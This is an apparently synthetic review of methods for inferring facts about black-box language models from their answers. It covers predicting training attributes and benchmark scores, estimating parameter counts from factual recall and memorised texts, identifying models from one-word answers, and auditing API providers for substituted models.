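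This shows that the map can detect the effect of a prompt, but not whether it can detect differences in training, because training never varied. The test was also easy, because 500 of the 550 sentences were copies of the other 50 with the name of a fruit added, so a held-out version could have ten near-duplicates among the references. Helm and colleagues accept that this probably affected the size of the errors, though not the comparison between larger and smaller sets of questions. The convergence experiments by Acharyya, Trosset and colleagues also varied only the prompt, using 50 sentences about Fisher for a language model and 100 artists' styles for an image generator.

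In the experiment most relevant to training attributes, Helm and colleagues fine-tuned 50 versions of Llama 2 7B Chat with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They trained each version on 500 question-and-answer pairs from Yahoo! Answers. Pairs from the topic "Politics & Government" stood in for sensitive data, and 25 versions had some of these pairs in their training data while the other 25 had none. The task was to tell the two groups apart.

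Ten questions about politics and government worked about as well as 50 questions on topics absent from all the fine-tuning data. An earlier section bounded the probability that $m$ random queries all miss a difference by $\rho^m$. If each relevant question had a 70% chance of missing the difference, this result would correspond to a chance of about 93% for each irrelevant one.

With enough questions, predictions were better than chance even when the questions were irrelevant. Helm and colleagues' explanation is that political data has its own patterns of wording, and training on it changes a model's answers on other subjects too.

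With the relevant questions, a version's position along the direction that best separated the two groups also correlated with how much sensitive data it had trained on. The rank correlation was 0.42, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relationship. With irrelevant questions it was 0.08, which could easily be chance. The reported p-values are consistent with a calculation on only the 25 versions trained on some sensitive data. If the calculation was limited to those versions, the 0.42 doesn't just reflect the difference between versions trained with and without sensitive data.

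This is good evidence that answers can reveal a difference in training data under favourable conditions. All 50 versions shared a base model, learning rate, batch size and dropout rate, so little else could affect their positions on the map. A commercial model would differ from its reference models in many more ways.

In the third experiment the models did differ in training, but Helm and colleagues predicted their behaviour, specifically how toxic and how biased each model's answers were. The 58 models came from one family tree, which developers had built by fine-tuning models and merging their weights. Given enough questions, copying the score of the nearest model on the map worked better than averaging the scores of the model's direct relatives in the family tree. They held out only one model at a time, so its relatives remained among the reference models.

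### Why the tests leave out a whole developer

A method can look more general than it is when the reference models include close relatives of the target. HELM-Lite, a widely used collection of test results, includes two numbered versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and a preview. If one version is the target and another is a reference, they will probably be neighbours on the map, and copying the reference's score will predict the target's well. That would show only that the method can identify a closely related model. The digit experiment had the same weakness, since some targets differed from a reference network only in their random seed.

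*Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (Helm, Johnson and Priebe, 2026) predicted the full benchmark scores of 95 models. Each prediction used the target model's answers to a few questions, along with the saved answers and known scores of reference models. The reference models excluded the target's whole family. Families correspond to developers, so for a Gemini target, Google's Gemma and PaLM-era models were also excluded. On MedQA, a set of 1,000 medical exam questions, the average error with 16 questions was 0.066 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the target's score on those 16 questions as the estimate gave an error of 0.087, and predicting the average score for every model gave 0.131.

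The advantage depends on having few questions. On mathematics problems, grading was slightly better at 16 questions (0.079 against 0.082) and much better at 64 (0.039 against 0.070).

Results also varied with the questions, the reference models and the embedding model. With fewer than ten questions, some random sets were much more useful than others, so Helm, Johnson and Priebe tried many sets on the reference models and kept the one whose map best fitted those models' known scores. With only 20 reference models, the median error on mathematics was 0.127, but the worst case was 0.427. On one mathematics task with a single question, the best of six embedding models gave about 20% less error than the worst.

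These methods need every model to have answered the same questions, which is often not the case for saved results. In a public store called Every Eval Ever, 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, extended the method to compare answers to similar questions. They first measure the affinity between two models:

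$$A_{ii'} = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{l} k_Q(u_j,u_l)\,k_R(x_{ij},x_{i'l})}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l} k_Q(u_j,u_l)}$$

Here $j$ runs over the questions model $i$ answered and $l$ over those model $i'$ answered. The vectors $u$ represent questions and the vectors $x$ represent answers. The weight $k_Q$ is higher for more similar questions, and $k_R$ measures how similar two answers are. The affinity is therefore an average similarity between answers, weighted by how similar their questions are. The squared distance between two models is $A_{ii} + A_{i'i'} - 2A_{ii'}$, and the rest of the procedure is as before. If $k_Q$ is 1 for identical questions and 0 otherwise, only shared questions count, as in the original method.

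The table gives average errors when each model answered its own random selection of questions.

| Method | HELM-Lite, 1 question per task | HELM-Lite, 8 per task | Every Eval Ever, 1 per task | Every Eval Ever, 8 per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading the answers | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.224 | 0.081 |
| Map from identical questions | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.116 | 0.078 |
| Map from similar questions | 0.137 | 0.109 | 0.070 | 0.060 |
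| Similar questions plus grading | 0.126 | 0.073 | 0.068 | 0.050 |

The map uses answers from all the tasks, so "1 question per task" means 18 answers per model on HELM-Lite and 16 on Every Eval Ever. The method can also predict a score on a task even if the target model has answered none of that task's questions. With all the models and half the results available, its error on Every Eval Ever was 0.070, compared with 0.096 for a method that uses only other scores. On HELM-Lite the two methods' errors were almost equal, at 0.104 and 0.105.

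Helm, Ghosh and colleagues also exclude every model by the target's developer, so that predictions "never lean on near-duplicate siblings". They describe the resulting errors as conservative, since someone testing a new version of a familiar model could keep its siblings as references. But the exclusion is appropriate when the target comes from an unfamiliar developer.

The precaution would matter even more for predicting training attributes. Developers probably reuse data and methods from one model to the next, so a classifier could identify the developer and predict its usual choices without detecting the attribute itself. Excluding one developer's models may not be enough. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, one of the 58 models in the family-tree experiment, is another developer's version of a Mistral model and would stay in the reference set if only Mistral's own models were removed.

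Benchmark scores are also easier to predict than most training attributes, because the answers used to draw the map come from the same tests that determine the score. The optimiser and batch size are not linked to the answers this directly.

Predictions are least reliable for models beyond the range of the reference models. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues average the scores of the five nearest reference models, so their method can't predict a score higher than the highest of those five. The same limit would apply to any numerical attribute predicted this way, including the parameter count of a model larger than all the reference models.

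## Estimating a language model's parameter count from factual questions

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested language models on 1,400 factual questions, fitted a line relating score to size among open models (those whose developers publish the weights), and used the line to estimate the size of closed models. The commercial models that outsiders most want to measure may be larger than any model of known size. A fitted line can still estimate their size, unlike an average of the nearest reference models.

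The first version, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, six times as many as the largest open model used to fit the line. An outside reanalysis then gave 1.5 trillion, and Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion. The first version's line fitted the open models well, and model size accounted for about 92% of the variation in their scores.

### Why facts take up parameters

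A language model can calculate 17 × 23 without having stored the answer. It can't calculate that the town of Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810, so it has to store that fact. Li calls such facts incompressible. If a model can store at most $b$ bits per parameter, then holding $F$ bits of facts takes at least

$$N \ge \frac{F}{b}$$

parameters. Li takes $b$ to be between 2 and 4, based on earlier experiments that measured about 2 and about 3.6.

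The exact number of bits per parameter is uncertain. *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports 3.0 to 3.3 for models with 10 and 25 million parameters, and 2.5 to 2.7 for models with 50 million, all with ordinary 16-bit weights. It also reports that models with weights stored at very low precision can lose much of their knowledge about individuals while keeping the general sentence patterns. Factual questions would therefore underestimate the parameter count of a model compressed this heavily.

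The storage limit alone is of little use for estimating a model's size. If a founding year could plausibly be any of 500 years, the right one takes about 9 bits to store, or 4.5 parameters at 2 bits each. At that rate, all 1,400 answers would fit in about 6,300 parameters, which is no constraint on a model with billions. The questions are only a sample of what a model knows, and turning that sample into an estimate requires reference models of known size. The estimates therefore rest on the fitted line, and the storage limit mainly explains why such a line might exist.

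### Seven tiers and a straight line

Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing them on six "landmark" models of increasing ability. A question belongs to the tier of the first landmark that answers it correctly.

| Tier | First landmark to answer correctly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* |
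| 3 | Qwen 3, 32 billion | Year of the Battle of Hastings |
| 4 | Qwen 3, 235 billion | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5, about 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, size undisclosed | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia |
| 7 | None | Country where Tadekho Hill is located |

GPT-5 wrote many of the easy questions. A model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned, so most of the hard ones came from Wikidata, a public database, and from records of computer scientists. The target model had to name each scientist's research field and one of their papers, systems, institutions or co-authors.

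In the first version, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. An answer that named a scientist's field without supporting detail scored 0.5. Another language model graded the answers. A model's overall score $A$ is the average of its seven tier scores.

Larger models remember rarer facts, so each tier's scores rise steeply over a different range of sizes. The average of seven staggered curves is close to a straight line when size is on a logarithmic scale:

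$$A = 0.147\,\log_{10} N + 0.132$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters in billions, and each tenfold increase in size adds 14.7 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solved the equation for $N$. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9%, so

$$\log_{10} N = \frac{0.719 - 0.132}{0.147} \approx 3.99, \qquad N \approx 9{,}800$$

That is 9.8 trillion parameters. The published 9.7 trillion differs only because of rounding.

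Small changes in the score make a large difference to this estimate. One extra percentage point, or 14 questions, multiplies it by $10^{0.01/0.147}$, or about 1.17. A model that correctly answered 14 questions it had previously refused would therefore appear 17% larger. Ten extra points would make it appear almost five times as large.

### How a good fit leaves wide intervals

The fit used 89 open models and had an $R^2$ of 0.917, meaning that the line accounts for about 92% of the variation in scores. But the largest model is about 12,000 times the size of the smallest, and across such a wide range a line can have a high $R^2$ even if its size estimates for individual models are off by a factor of two or three.

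The scores were typically about 4.2 points from the line, which corresponds to a factor of 1.9 in size. The resulting 90% interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, which for GPT-5.5 is 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters. When Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size from the rest, 68.5% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 87.6% within a factor of three.

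Some errors were much larger. The line predicted about 490 billion parameters for Nvidia's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and about 18 billion for Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout. The test was also fairly easy because, unlike Helm and colleagues' test for benchmark scores, it didn't leave out all of a developer's models at once.

Extrapolating beyond the largest open model adds a risk that this test can't measure. Open models of every size score close to zero on tier 6, so they provide almost no information about how quickly tier-6 scores rise with size. GPT-5.5 scored 43.2% on that tier with reasoning on. That tier-6 score added 6.2 points to its overall score and multiplied its estimated size by about 2.6. More than half of the estimated 9.7 trillion parameters therefore comes from a tier on which the open models barely differ.

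The estimates have one rough outside check. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*, Musk told investors that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. That implies about 3 trillion each, and the first version's estimates were 2.1 and 3.2 trillion.

### A floor in the code

Two outside researchers reran Li's code and found that it replaced every negative tier score with zero, although according to the paper these scores could go below zero. Li acknowledges the discrepancy in the revised paper and thanks them for finding it. An AI coding agent wrote the code and the paper under Li's direction.

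This floor matters because small models often answer hard questions incorrectly instead of refusing. Suppose a small model's tier scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.8, −0.9 and −0.9. Its average is −0.24 without the floor and 0.20 with it. If it refused every hard question, its average would be 0.20 either way.

The floor raises the scores of small models that guess and leaves the best models almost unchanged, which flattens the line. On a flatter line, the same difference in score implies a larger difference in size. In the revised data, with a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, a tenfold increase in size adds 16.5 percentage points to the score with the floor and 29.5 without it.

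The two researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as flawed. A quarter of the questions about computer scientists used a name shared by at least two researchers with 50 or more citations each. Other questions used a place or institution name shared by at least three Wikidata entries.

Without the floor, $R^2$ fell from 0.917 to about 0.815. With the flawed questions also removed, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. Each estimate lies outside the other's interval. The intervals reflect how far models scatter around a given line, but not the uncertainty about which line to use.

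The corrected line was more accurate for Kimi K2.5, one of the few open models with around a trillion parameters. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, and the corrected line estimated 680 billion, while the original line estimated 3.1 trillion. That is some evidence for the lower estimates, but Kimi K2.5 is also the landmark that defines tier 5, so the way the tiers were defined makes its scores unusual. The two researchers didn't treat 1.5 trillion as a reliable estimate either.

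### Twelve scoring choices and a revised paper

Li replied with estimates for twelve combinations of how heavily to penalise wrong answers, whether to apply the floor, and which open models to fit. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li accepted that the method can't yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

The revised paper repeats much of this comparison with 93 open models and a cleaned set of questions. The table shows both sets of results when the fit includes all the open models.

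| Penalty for a wrong answer | Floor at zero | $R^2$, 89 models | GPT-5.5 (trillions) | $R^2$, 93 models | GPT-5.5 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No effect | 0.908 | 7.6 | 0.910 | 4.7 |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.920 | 8.3 | 0.935 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.878 | 3.1 | 0.905 | 2.2 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.917 | 8.8 | 0.934 | 4.9 |
| 1 | No | 0.784 | 1.9 | 0.830 | 1.5 |

The 8.8 trillion for the original rule is lower than the published 9.7 trillion because it is for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning.

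Rules with nearly the same $R^2$ can give different estimates, so choosing the rule with the highest $R^2$ doesn't solve the problem. With a penalty of 0.25 in the revised data, removing the floor lowers $R^2$ only from 0.936 to 0.931, but it lowers the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 4.1 to 3.0 trillion parameters. $R^2$ also measures only how well a rule fits the open models, and a rule that fits them well can still give poor estimates for closed models that refuse more often.

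Li now applies no penalty, so tier scores can't be negative and the floor has no effect. Nobody can then adjust either setting to get a preferred answer. That is a sensible reason to drop the penalty, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate. The revised line has an $R^2$ of 0.910 and a 90% interval that extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For GPT-5.5, the interval is roughly 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

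The estimates also changed for reasons other than the scoring rule. With no penalty in either case, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell from 7.6 trillion parameters in the reply to 4.7 trillion in the revision, presumably because the revision used cleaned questions and different reference models. The published estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 fell further, from 4.0 trillion in the first version to 538 billion.

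### What survived

Larger open models still consistently answer more questions about obscure facts correctly. The slope varies between fits, but every fit in the table has an $R^2$ of at least 0.78.

Another surviving result concerns time. On many benchmarks, newer models outperform older ones of the same size. The "Densing Law" puts this in numbers: the capability a developer can get from each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that applied to factual recall, scores at a fixed size would rise by

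$$\frac{0.136 \times \log_{10} 2}{3.5} \approx 0.0117$$

or 1.17 percentage points a month, where 0.136 is the slope of the line fitted to the 96 open models with known release dates. Li measured a change of −0.10 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to +0.08. The two outside researchers got similar results after allowing for differences between developers and model families, both with and without the floor.

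This makes factual questions a better basis for size estimates than reasoning tests. Li found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month among models of the same size, so a line fitted to older models' scores would greatly overestimate the size of newer models. With factual questions, the same line can be used for models from 2023 and 2026.

The answers also seem to reflect the total size of *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Among the 37 such models in the first version, $R^2$ was 0.79 for total parameters and 0.51 for active parameters. This gap exaggerates the difference, because the active counts cover a narrower range, which tends to lower $R^2$. The outside researchers instead compared typical prediction errors, which were 1.49-fold for total parameters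 and 1.69-fold for active ones.

### Refusals, reasoning and training data

When GPT-4.1 fails to answer an obscure question correctly, it gives a wrong answer rather than refusing about 98% of the time. Claude models do so about 11% of the time on average. Their estimated sizes therefore depend on how much more a wrong answer is penalized than a refusal. In the revised paper, GPT-4.1 appears four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7 when there is no penalty (2.2 trillion parameters against 538 billion). With a penalty of one point, both are estimated at 1.2 trillion. With two points, Opus 4.7 appears slightly larger.

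A change in a developer's refusal policy can look like a large change in model size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% with no penalty, and its successor Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. Refusals on tier 5 questions rose from 15% to 85%. From these scores, the revised line would put the older model at about 1.1 trillion parameters and the newer one at 49 billion. The newer model is much more likely to have become more cautious than to be 22 times smaller.

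Li treats the estimates for cautious models as lower bounds, since these models may refuse questions they could answer correctly. That is reasonable for refusals, but other errors can make an estimate too high. The first version's line put Meta's two 70-billion-parameter Llama models at 3.5 to 4.2 times their true size, so its estimates aren't lower bounds in general.

Reasoning before answering also tends to raise the estimate, even though it adds no parameters. Li compared 27 pairs of model variants, one with extended reasoning and one without. Reasoning raised the score by an average of 2.2 points, which corresponds to a 41% increase in estimated size. For Claude Opus 4.6, the gain was 4.9 points, which more than doubled the estimate. Reasoning probably helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored, since the gain was largest on tiers 3 and 4 and disappeared on tier 7. In the first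 version of Li's paper, the main table of closed models gives only the higher-scoring variant of each pair.

Training data is harder to allow for, because closed developers rarely describe it. Whether a model knows a fact depends on how often its training data contained that fact. In a group of 78 Wikidata questions, views of the relevant Wikipedia page had a correlation of 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly. Founding years were easier for journals than for towns of similar prominence, probably because every citation of an article names the journal and a year. A developer who repeats encyclopaedias many times in the training data, or filters out obscure web pages, will change a model's score without changing its size. This is a distribution shift between open and closed developers, the same kind of problem that made metamodels for image classifiers fail.

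Distillation could raise or lower the estimate. A small model trained on a larger one's answers could learn many rare facts if the answers are full of them, or very few if they are mostly worked solutions to mathematics problems, though it still can't store more than its parameters allow. Li lists distillation, refusals and other later training among the reasons models deviate from the line, but the calibration doesn't separate these effects. If a model secretly looked up answers online, its score would no longer indicate its size.

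Most of these problems make a low score ambiguous. A large model can score badly because it refuses to answer, its training data lacked the facts, or its developer compressed it. It is harder for a small model to score well, since that requires recalling many obscure facts, so a lower bound on size is easier to defend than an estimate.

### Lower bounds from famous texts

Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, takes this more cautious approach. The method measures how well a model continues passages from texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*, the Bible and the US Constitution. It relies on two assumptions:

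- Famous texts make up about the same part of every large model's training data.
- A model's size affects how accurately it predicts the next word of these texts more than all other differences between models do.

Nikolić tested whether a model could supply the next word of passages from 37 famous texts, using 100 passages from each text at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. Nikolić gave the model each passage in five differently worded prompts and counted the passage as correct if any of the five answers was right. For each text and length, Nikolić recorded the raw accuracy and the accuracy minus the model's accuracy on four obscure texts. This gives 37 × 6 × 2 = 444 numbers per model and takes 123,000 queries.

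*Principal component analysis* then reduces these numbers to a single index $z$ for each model, the weighted sum of the 444 accuracies that varies most from model to model. The analysis does not use the models' sizes. If the models had differed mainly in training time, $z$ would have reflected that instead, which is why the second assumption is necessary.

For 19 *dense* models, which use all their parameters for every token, the fitted curve was

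$$\hat{N} = 41.18\,e^{0.62z}$$

with $\hat{N}$ in billions. A model with $z = 0$ has an estimated 41 billion parameters, and each further unit of $z$ multiplies the estimate by 1.86. The curve's $R^2$ was 0.95. When Nikolić left out each model in turn, every prediction was within a factor of two.

This is better than Li's held-out accuracy, but the task was easier because the 19 models ranged only from 8 to 405 billion parameters and most were closely related to another model in the set. For example, the two largest were both Hermes models with 405 billion parameters, and two versions of Llama had 70 billion.

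A second method tests whether one model is larger than another. For each text, it averages the difference in the two models' accuracy over the six lengths, then checks whether these averages favour one model more consistently than chance would explain. It counts each text as a single piece of evidence because a model that has seen an unusual amount of *Moby-Dick* will do well on it at every length. Across 342 ordered pairs of dense models, about 91% of the test's findings that one model was larger were correct.

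The final lower bound is the larger of half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the target significantly outperforms. Nikolić tested it on 16 mixture-of-experts models of known size. All 16 bounds were valid, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Kimi K2.5 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro both have about a trillion parameters, but their bounds were 405 billion and 111 billion, respectively.

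Nikolić argues that the curve can't overestimate the size of a mixture-of-experts model, because each prediction uses only some of the parameters. But in one of the 16 results, the curve estimated 302 billion parameters for WizardLM-2, which has 176 billion. The lower bound of 151 billion was valid only because the method halves the estimate. The bounds therefore have a good record on these models but aren't guaranteed to hold.

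The evidence for the first assumption is also weaker than it looks. Nikolić ranked the 37 texts by accuracy for each of 56 models and found that the rankings agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.91. But a developer who repeated every famous book twice as often would raise a model's accuracy on all of them and could leave the ranking unchanged. On the four obscure texts, the average correlation was 0.43, but rankings of so few texts are very noisy.

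The table compares the bounds for some closed models with the first version of Li's estimates.

| Model | Nikolić's lower bound (billions) | Li's first estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 5,300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 | 1,700 |
| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 2,200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 1,000 |
| GPT-4o | 111 | 720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 104 | 207 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35 | 158 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 65 |

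Each estimate is above the corresponding bound, so the two sets of results are compatible. Nikolić also cites a gap between 12 and 137 billion for "GPT Mini", but those figures are for different models. The 12 billion figure is the bound for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 mini, while 137 billion is the lower end of Li's interval for GPT-5 Mini.

Between the two Haiku models, Li's estimate fell by more than half while Nikolić's bound rose. Li and Nikolić both attribute the fall to the newer model's greater tendency to refuse. The methods conflict more clearly on Claude Sonnet 4, whose bound of 405 billion parameters is over eight times the 49 billion that its factual score implies on the revised line. A cautious model should be less likely to refuse to complete a line from a famous book than to answer a question about an obscure scientist.

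The famous-text method works only if the tester can switch reasoning off, since a model could otherwise work out the next word. It would also underestimate a model's size if heavy fine-tuning on computer code made the model forget literature, or if a developer deliberately trained the model not to reproduce famous books.

Models with equal lower bounds can differ in size, so the equal bounds for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 don't support Nikolić's interpretation that OpenAI stopped increasing the size of its models. Four of the open mixture-of-experts models also had a bound of 111 billion parameters, the size of Command A, a dense model they outperformed, but their true sizes ranged from 397 billion to a trillion.

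## Identifying a language model and its relatives from short answers

Recognising a known language model is much easier than estimating its size or predicting how its developer trained it. Parikh picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of tests, using one-word answers to 40 everyday questions. Random guessing would succeed 1.1% of the time.

Identifying a model is easier than predicting how it was trained, because identification can use any difference between models, whatever caused it. A metamodel that predicts the optimiser needs a pattern that models trained with Adam share and other models lack. An identifier can also compare the target's answers with earlier answers from the same model.

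### Scoring one-word answers

All but one of Parikh's 96 questions have the form "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Models mostly give the same popular answers, but each also has unusual answers that it tends to repeat. Parikh asked each model nearly every question at least eight times and counted the answers, which gives the model's *profile*. A set of new answers then gets a score under each profile $m$:

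$$\text{score}(m) = \sum_{(c,a)} \ln\frac{n_m(c,a)+0.1}{N_m(c)+0.1\,V_c}$$

Here $c$ is a question and $a$ is the target's answer to it. Model $m$'s profile contains $N_m(c)$ answers to that question, and $n_m(c,a)$ of them are $a$. $V_c$ is one more than the number of distinct answers to the question across all the models. The fraction estimates how likely model $m$ is to give answer $a$, and the method predicts the model with the highest total. Without the added 0.1, a single answer missing from a model's profile would rule that model out.

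Take an invented example. Asked to name a smell, model A answered "petrichor" six times and "lavender" twice, while model B answered "lavender" all eight times. The whole panel gave nine different answers, so $V_c$ is 10 and the denominator is 9 for both models. If the target answers "petrichor", the scores are

$$\text{A: } \ln\frac{6.1}{9} \approx -0.39 \qquad \text{B: } \ln\frac{0.1}{9} \approx -4.50$$

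The answer "petrichor" is 61 times as likely under A's profile as under B's. "Lavender" is about 4 times as likely under B's profile as under A's, so three "lavender" answers would roughly offset one "petrichor".

The table gives the accuracy for different numbers of questions.

| Questions | Exact model, one answer each (%) | Right family, one answer each (%) | Exact model, two answers each (%) |
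|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1 | 39.9 | 41.5 |
| 10 | 54.5 | 63.6 | 68.0 |
| 20 | 78.2 | 84.9 | 90.7 |
| 40 | 92.5 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
| 96 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 98.7 |

The test answers came from the same collection runs as the profiles, which could make the task easier. Parikh therefore also queried ten of the models through a second host, under code names. The method identified all ten using all the questions, and eight using the 20 best questions. Ten models is a small test, and some of the profiles may already have included answers from that host.

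Accuracy depends heavily on the scoring rule. On the same answers to 40 questions, Parikh's rule was right 92% of the time, compared with 65% for choosing the model with the most similar distribution of answers, as Bruckner does. One answer per question is too few to estimate a distribution, but a single answer can still help identify a model if only that model tends to give it.

### Questions designed to expose differences

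Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) found in *LLMmap* that asking a model its name is an unreliable way to identify it. Most models they tested couldn't name their own version, and some named the wrong developer. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, identified itself as GPT-3. The researchers attribute this to developers often training models on text from other companies' models, usually OpenAI's. An operator can also instruct a model to give a false name.

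A wrong answer can still help identify a model if the model gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions that different models answer differently but each model answers similarly under different instructions. "Who created you?" worked well. So did harmful requests, because models word their refusals differently. They chose eight questions from about 50 candidates and trained a neural network to recognise models from the replies. The network identified 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy.

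The network was trained on simulated applications with varied instructions and sampling settings so that it would learn to ignore those differences. Parikh's method needs more questions but no neural network, and an auditor can see exactly which answers decided the result.

### Checking whether a service provides the model it advertises

An auditor who already knows which model a service claims to provide can ask a narrower question: do its answers come from the same distribution as that model's? Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect text from a trusted copy of the model, $P$, and from the service, $Q$, using the same prompts. They then compute

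$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average similarity between two texts from $P$, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ is the same for $Q$, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ is the average similarity between a text from $P$ and one from $Q$. Similarity here means the number of positions at which two texts have the same token or character. If the service runs the same model, texts from $P$ and $Q$ are as similar to each other as texts from a single source, and the result is close to zero. Simulations with the trusted copy show how far from zero it could be by chance.

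With about ten texts for each of 25 prompts, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models with compressed weights or a hidden watermark, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

The finding that 11 of 31 Llama services differed from Meta's weights came from this test. One service's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The test shows that a service differs from the reference but not why. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) introduced a successor that needs only one call per prompt. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) extended audits to "shadow APIs", which resell access to models.

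In October 2026 Parikh audited 96 endpoints on OpenRouter, each one provider's version of one of 13 open models. Ninety-two matched the advertised model. The table shows the other four.

| Advertised model | Closest match | Rank of advertised model among 94 | Parikh's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | 91 | Another model substituted |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | 2 | Probably K2.5 with reasoning off |
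| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | 4 | Unresolved |

The bills provided separate evidence about the Maverick endpoint. Models split text into tokens differently, so the number of tokens charged for a message depends on the model. For three test messages, the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 tokens. These counts match Gemma 4's exactly, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. The endpoint also gave its name as Gemma 4 in two of three replies. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and within a week of Parikh's report it no longer listed the endpoint.

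The Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered without reasoning first, unlike other providers' endpoints for the model. When Parikh turned reasoning off at those providers, the three that returned usable answers also matched Kimi K2. So we can't tell from the answers whether the endpoint served K2.5 with reasoning off or K2 sold under the newer name.

The Mistral endpoint belongs to Mistral itself, which may be serving a newer release under the older name. The DeepSeek endpoint's closest match changed to Grok 4.5 in later runs, so neither the earlier match nor the later one is good evidence of which model the endpoint was running.

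Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers' endpoints for the same model and flagged 22 as different, but 18 of those still matched the advertised model. An endpoint can therefore differ measurably from the others without serving a different model.

Parikh did not test a way to reject models outside the panel of 94, so the method labels an unfamiliar model as its closest match in the panel.

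### How added text changes the answers

A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives. This can include a *system prompt*, a set of instructions that an operator places before the user's message. If the instructions are $s$ and the question is $x$, the model computes $f(s,x)$ instead of $f(x)$, so its answer may change even though its weights stay the same.

Parikh measured how system prompts affect identification with 14 models, using profiles built without a system prompt. Adding "You are a helpful assistant." lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." lowered it by 9 to 16. Collecting more answers recovered much of the lost accuracy. With 31 questions asked four times each, accuracy was 94% under the first prompt and 91% under the second.

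A provider can add a system prompt even when the auditor sends none, and the number of input tokens billed sometimes reveals it. For the question "What is today's date?", OpenRouter charged for 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with xAI's Grok 4.7. Differences in how the models split text into tokens can't plausibly explain a hundredfold gap. But a normal bill doesn't rule out added text, because five models gave the correct date even though their bills included no extra tokens.

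Added prompts are a serious problem for equality tests. Parikh cites AgentProv, another audit method, whose developers found that an added prompt made Gao and colleagues' test reject honest models 67% of the time, and that test's rank-based successor reject them 53% of the time. Rejecting them is reasonable if the auditor wants to detect any change in the service, but wrong if the auditor wants to know whether the weights are the same.

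The provider's software and hardware can also affect a model's answers. Bruckner compared models by their one-word answers, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The median distance was 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.227 between two providers of the same model, and 0.463 between different models. Two providers' versions of Llama 3.2 3B were 0.716 apart. A metamodel for training attributes would have the same problem, since added text or an altered setup could make a target look as if its developer had trained it differently.

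### Shared mistakes as evidence of descent

A target that matches no known model may still descend from one. Li looked for such relationships, or *lineage*, in the answers to the obscure factual questions used to estimate model sizes. Two models that know a fact will both give the right answer, so agreement on right answers says little about descent. Agreement on wrong answers says more, because there are usually many ways to be wrong. Li's *hallucination similarity* measures this:

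$$\text{similarity}(A,B) = \frac{\text{questions on which A and B give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that A and B both answer wrongly}}$$

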